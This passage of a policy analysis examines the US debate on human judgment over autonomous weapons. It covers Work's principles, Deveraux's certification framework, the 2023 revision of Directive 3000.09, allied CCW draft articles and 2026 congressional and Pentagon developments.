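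In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his combat experience to make a more limited argument for human judgment. He was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his soldiers to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that AI should have informed his decision but should not make such decisions, because close combat requires people to read intent and context. He grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in open ocean and in structured airspace.

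His story fits his conclusion poorly, because a person with plenty of information made the mistake. He also believes that more data and computing power will not close the gap, but one firefight cannot establish that. His distinction between environments is still useful. He would accept autonomy in places much like those where Work's historical examples look safest. Neither man offers combat evidence that a weapon can choose human targets well in a crowded street.

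### Work's replies

Work's first reply is that constant supervision is impractical. The military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher support this more broadly in *Out of the Loop* (2013) than the example of the 40 skeets does. They argue that remote control takes many people (by one estimate, at least 55 for a single Predator drone), that an enemy can jam the link, and that combat may become too fast for human operators.

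The point about jamming is strong, because a missile that must wait for permission over a broken link is useless. But on long flights into enemy territory, where jamming is a serious threat, a commander's information is also likely to go out of date. The practical case for autonomy and the humanitarian case against it are therefore both strong for the same weapons. Some partial solutions need no supervisor. The ICRC discusses fail-safes that deactivate a system when it malfunctions or meets an unknown environment, and a timer can end the search without a data link.

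Work also objects that nobody demands such supervision of unguided weapons. He is right, and those weapons often hit things their users did not intend to hit. But a gunner chooses roughly where and when a shell will land, while the user of a searching weapon chooses only the limits within which it may strike. Work's comparison with unguided weapons therefore fits the CBU-105 much better than LOCAAS.

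Each side picks the comparison that helps its case. Work compares autonomous weapons with unguided ones, while the ICRC prefers to compare them with weapons that a person directs at a specifically chosen target. On that basis, the ICRC argues that autonomous weapons reduce precision. This is too sweeping, since a weapon that homes in on tanks may well hit fewer houses than an unguided bomb.

Finally, Work warns that a blanket rule on supervision could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. He gives no example, and the history of the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces might instead adapt a precise weapon to the rule, as the Royal Air Force did. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an earlier version of the missile worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement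 to modify it so that a person could select its target by laser. One case doesn't settle the matter, and Work's warning would be stronger against an enemy whose air defences or jamming kept people from selecting targets that way. It would be weaker if the rule applied only to weapons that choose their own targets, because commanders could still use other guided weapons.

### Who answers for a machine's error

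Under principle 3, responsibility stays with people, but Work doesn't say which people. He writes that if the outcome of an attack is uncertain, humans must take responsibility for that uncertainty. The commander who authorised the attack is the obvious candidate, but may have no control over several of the causes that Work tells investigators to consider under principle 7, such as faulty design and inadequate testing.

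Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how this could leave an "accountability gap". Suppose a weapon attacks civilians in a way that would be a crime if a person had chosen to do it. The commander can blame the software, the programmers can blame the conditions of use, and the officials who reviewed the weapon can say nobody could have predicted its behaviour. Criminal liability usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a court may find none of these in anyone.

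Ordinary weapons can also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime, for example when a bomb's guidance fails. The objection to autonomous weapons must therefore be that they make such cases more common or harder to investigate. That is plausible for a weapon that searches for a long time and whose behaviour its users cannot explain, but much less so for the CBU-105, because investigators can ask why someone chose that group of vehicles.

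Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A military could likewise hold any officer who authorises an autonomous search responsible for whatever the weapon strikes. This would give commanders a strong reason to limit the area and duration of the search. It would also punish some of them for defects that only the manufacturer could have found, which is close to Moyes's complaint about the CCW principles.

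## How the principles were received, and US policy since 2021

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 without adopting Work's test for human judgment. The new directive does not mention his report, and neither do the draft articles on autonomous weapons that the United States and five allies proposed at the CCW two months later. The fullest response to the principles came from inside the US Army, almost five years after Work published them.

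### An Army officer builds on principle 6

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) starts from Work's complaint, which it quotes, that existing policies are not specific enough. Brennan Deveraux, an Army major and a researcher at the Army War College, gives his own views in the monograph. He thinks the complaint still holds for the 2023 directive, and notes that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in that short document. One of the directive's few rules for combat, that people must use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law, could apply to any weapon.

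Deveraux wants the Pentagon to set the required level of human involvement "along the lines of Work's proposed principle" (principle 6). Under his test, if a staff trained and certified on autonomous weapons has planned a lawful attack, the planning process supplies the judgment needed to launch. An inspector can check whether the staff held the right certificates and followed the process, but has no comparable way to check Work's phrase "tied directly". However, even a certified staff that plans carefully may not know about later changes, such as buses arriving after the planning is done.

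He builds the rest of his proposal on four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

The certification proposal adds detail to the training that Work calls for in principle 4. One organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be responsible for the doctrine and the courses. Operators would earn a formal qualification through classroom work and graded simulated missions.

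Authority concerns how senior the person who approves a launch must be, which Work leaves to the chain of command. A joint task force or division would control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. Deveraux opposes reserving the decision for the defense secretary or a theatre commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon. A battalion commander may well know the ground better than a more senior commander, but has a smaller staff to check who else is there.

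The restrictions matter most, because Work's principle 5 mentions limits on time and area without explaining how to set them. Deveraux would have staffs complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. They would also record why the mission needs an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy is disrupting communications. Like Work, he gives no figures, but he suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Work has no special rule for either. Deveraux would rather list what is forbidden than what is allowed, since permitting only targets such as air defences and tracked vehicles would make the weapons less useful. The drawback is that anything left off the list by oversight would be allowed.

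For accountability, Deveraux would have units investigate whenever an autonomous weapon did not perform as expected. That would include friendly fire such as the Patriot shootdowns, which fall outside Work's duty to investigate harm to noncombatants. Deveraux also proposes a database of mishaps, modelled on the way the military tracks aviation accidents. He adds that a commander or operator need not lose their job over a failed mission.

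Deveraux applies the pillars to hypothetical missions, and one of them shows how much still depends on the details. Loitering munitions watch a supply route that the enemy must use, and their settings might let them attack whenever three or more vehicles appear together. Three buses of evacuees would meet that condition, as would three civilian trucks, the kind of vehicle he had suggested putting off limits. He would also allow time limits, and later surveillance to confirm the strikes, but he accepts that a strike could happen without anyone knowing, in which case the unit could not investigate it.

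Work argues more broadly that people always control these weapons, because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. He would redefine the "loop" to include all of this, so that every weapon would count as under human control. A definition that every weapon meets cannot distinguish a careful launch from a reckless one, so that distinction has to come from the four pillars.

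Deveraux acknowledges that the emphasis on decisions before launch is not new. He cites a 2018 article by T. X. Hammes, a writer on future warfare, that described the human as starting the loop more than two years before Work's report. Deveraux also repeats Work's explanation of why LOCAAS never entered service, but he does not confirm it independently, since his only source is Work.

### Other writing on the same gap

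Criticism of Work's report is harder to find than criticism of the position he defends. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, at least conflicts with his premise. It argues that American policy already contains the rules and limits the UN General Assembly has called for. The policy does contain many of them, but Work complained more narrowly that no rule specified when a commander had exercised enough judgment.

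In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a CNA report published eight months after Work's, Stumborg, Roh and colleagues (2021) aimed to turn policies and ethical principles into requirements that engineers could use. Such requirements would help a designer more than an officer deciding whether to launch a weapon.

The clearest support for Work's principles therefore comes from the military. However, published citations don't reliably show who read the principles, because officials rarely cite sources in their policies.

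### Where US policy matches the principles

Several of Work's principles resemble later US policy mainly because they were already close to earlier US policy. In September 2020, seven months before his report, the US delegation to the CCW set out many of the same ideas in *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). The table compares Work's principles with that paper and with two texts from 2023: the revised directive, whose changes Scharre (2023) annotated in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, and *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States submitted with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

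| Work's principle (2021) | US paper (2020) | Revised directive (2023) | Draft articles (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible chain of command | Clear operational chain of command | No separate rule | Same requirement, in article 6 |
| 2. Only people start a kill chain | No direct match | No direct match | Commanders and operators must intend to strike military targets or keep the enemy out of a military area |
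| 3. Responsibility stays with people | Each person answers for his or her own decisions | Personnel remain responsible for AI | No weapons designed for attacks outside the responsibility of commanders and operators |
| 4. Enough information and training | Training, certification and good-faith use of information | Training, doctrine and clear controls | Training, plus a list of facts to weigh before an attack |
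| 5. Weapon may finish within bounds | Weapon may select targets the operator did not specifically intend | Attacks must stay within an intended time and area | Developers should consider limits on targets, time and area |
| 6. Launch decision can be enough; supervision optional | Monitoring is one possible precaution | "Appropriate" judgment still undefined; no general duty to supervise | Monitoring is one possible precaution |
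| 7. Act on faults and investigate | Incident reports, investigations and discipline | Monitoring for changes that could cause failures | Incident reports, investigations and discipline |

Principle 7 shows that a paper's later date alone is little evidence of Work's influence. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another American paper among the documents for the 2021 CCW sessions, which began about three months after Work's report. As Deveraux quotes it, that paper called for incident-reporting procedures, investigations and "disciplinary and punitive measures as appropriate". All of this wording was already in the 2020 paper.

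The 2020 paper also answers two questions that Work leaves open. It names the people who may be responsible: designers, developers, the officials who approve a purchase or deployment, commanders and operators. It also states explicitly that an operator may lawfully use a weapon to attack targets he did not specifically intend to strike. He can do this if the whole area is a military objective, or if he means to hit military targets that may appear there and the weapon is reliable enough to attack only those. He must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, including those likely to be in the area while the weapon operates. But the paper adds that accidental harm from a malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war, so it does little to close the accountability gap.

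The training rule in the 2023 directive is very close to the one in principle 4. Under both, commanders and operators should understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Work probably took the wording from the older version of the directive, because Scharre flags the significant changes in the 2023 version and does not mark this passage as new.

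### What changed in the 2023 directive

The best evidence for Work's influence on the directive is its new limit on area. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and the revision added a geographic area and other constraints. Work had asked for "spatial and temporal bounds" and written that the risk from LOCAAS grew with its search area. Two of his reviewers also worked on the directive, Scharre on the original and Horowitz on the revision. Schneider (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Anthropic v DoW*, introduces Horowitz as the official who wrote the revision.

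Work could therefore have influenced the change, though no document credits him with it, and the reviewers could equally have given him the idea. A 2018 American paper for the CCW, which Deveraux quotes, had already described programming a weapon to operate only within certain geographic boundaries.

Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area. The directive sets no maximum for either, so commanders still have wide discretion. If a weapon cannot stay within its limits, the directive requires it to end the attack or get new instructions. Work's principles do not cover this case. The requirement would not protect the evacuees beside the launcher, because they arrive inside the area and before the time runs out.

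The revision also defines "specific target group", a term that had confused readers of the old directive. The term covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document. Applying the definition to artillery, Deveraux says that a weapon sent to strike one battery at its suspected location is attacking a target group, while a weapon sent to hunt for artillery in enemy territory is not. It remains unclear how recent the information about the suspected location must be.

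Some of the other changes made the rules stricter. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those officials reviewed. Before development begins, reviewers must now consider how forces plan to use the weapon and what risk it poses to anything that is not a target. This partly addresses Work's complaint that policy did not connect the decision to use a weapon with what the weapon does next.

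Elsewhere, the Pentagon relaxed its rules. Testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, rather than "ensure" it. Supervised weapons can now defend a base from a distance, or protect uncrewed vehicles, without going through the senior review. A single approving official can now ask the Deputy Secretary to waive that review in an emergency.

### The allied proposal at the CCW

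The draft articles come close to principle 6 on supervision, since monitoring appears only in a list of precautions that commanders might find feasible. They place more duties on the commander before launch. He may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence, which can depend on how well the functions work, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. In judging the likely harm, he should consider available information about civilians in the area for as long as the weapon will operate. A commander who knew of an evacuation would have to take it into account.

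But the articles do not include the central idea of Work's proposal, that a decision to launch satisfies a standard of human judgment. They also create no new legal obligations and are presented as a clarification of existing law.

The allied draft suggests measures to limit "the duration, geographical scope, and scale" of a weapon's operation, and Deveraux quotes the same words from the CCW expert group's report of May 2023. The group is much more likely to have taken them from the draft than from Work's report.

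### New rules under discussion in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). As the 3 September deadline approached, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, urged the Pentagon to write human control into the rules and worry less about definitions. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

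In July, Noah Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. One of his examples is Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups by hand, but the drones could identify and rank targets and keep flying after they lost the pilot's signal. Under Work's principles, the classification would hardly matter, because a person had decided to attack particular groups of targets.

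CSIS proposes treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which raises a harder problem for Work. He relies on the judgment of the person who starts the attack. If software has already found and ranked the targets, that person may be approving a list without time to check it.

Congress, meanwhile, was considering a rule that conflicts with principle 6, since Work opposed a blanket requirement for human supervision. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, unlike the directive, specifies some of what that requires. Systems must allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes that enable manual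 control, and keep records of how they selected targets.

The severity of the conflict depends on how the words are interpreted in practice. A rule that a system must *allow* supervision applies to its equipment, so a commander might comply by launching a missile with a data link that nobody uses. The missile would still need the link, which Work says would have added cost and vulnerabilities to LOCAAS. Making the CBU-105 comply would be even harder, because its skeets attack within seconds and manual control would have little effect. If a self-destruct timer counted as a way to terminate, it would meet only one of the requirements.

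The committee's text also goes beyond principle 7. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much like Deveraux's database. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In the same draft, the senators urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

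The Arms Control Association says the language came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the language into the draft. In June it was still only a committee recommendation.

The Pentagon's plans make these questions more pressing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and Vincent (2026) described the next steps in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Earlier that year, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Hegseth had ordered his department to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to give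 the military unrestricted access to its models. The dispute was partly about "fully autonomous weapons", and Horowitz complained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody understands the phrase.

### No mandate for a treaty

Work hoped his principles would shape the American position abroad and lay a foundation for international norms. In November 2026 a CCW conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

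The United States had resisted such a treaty for years. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. In response, the State Department (2023) told Breaking Defense in written answers that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiations. It preferred non-binding guidelines and work on how existing law applies. The United States took a similar approach in a later submission to the UN, offering the draft articles and Directive 3000.09 as examples of what states could do.

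Other governments also objected to the vocabulary. Russia told the CCW's expert group in 2024 that it was inappropriate to bring "meaningful human control" into the talks because the concept had no general relation to law. The group works by consensus, so one state's objection can keep a standard out of its conclusions.
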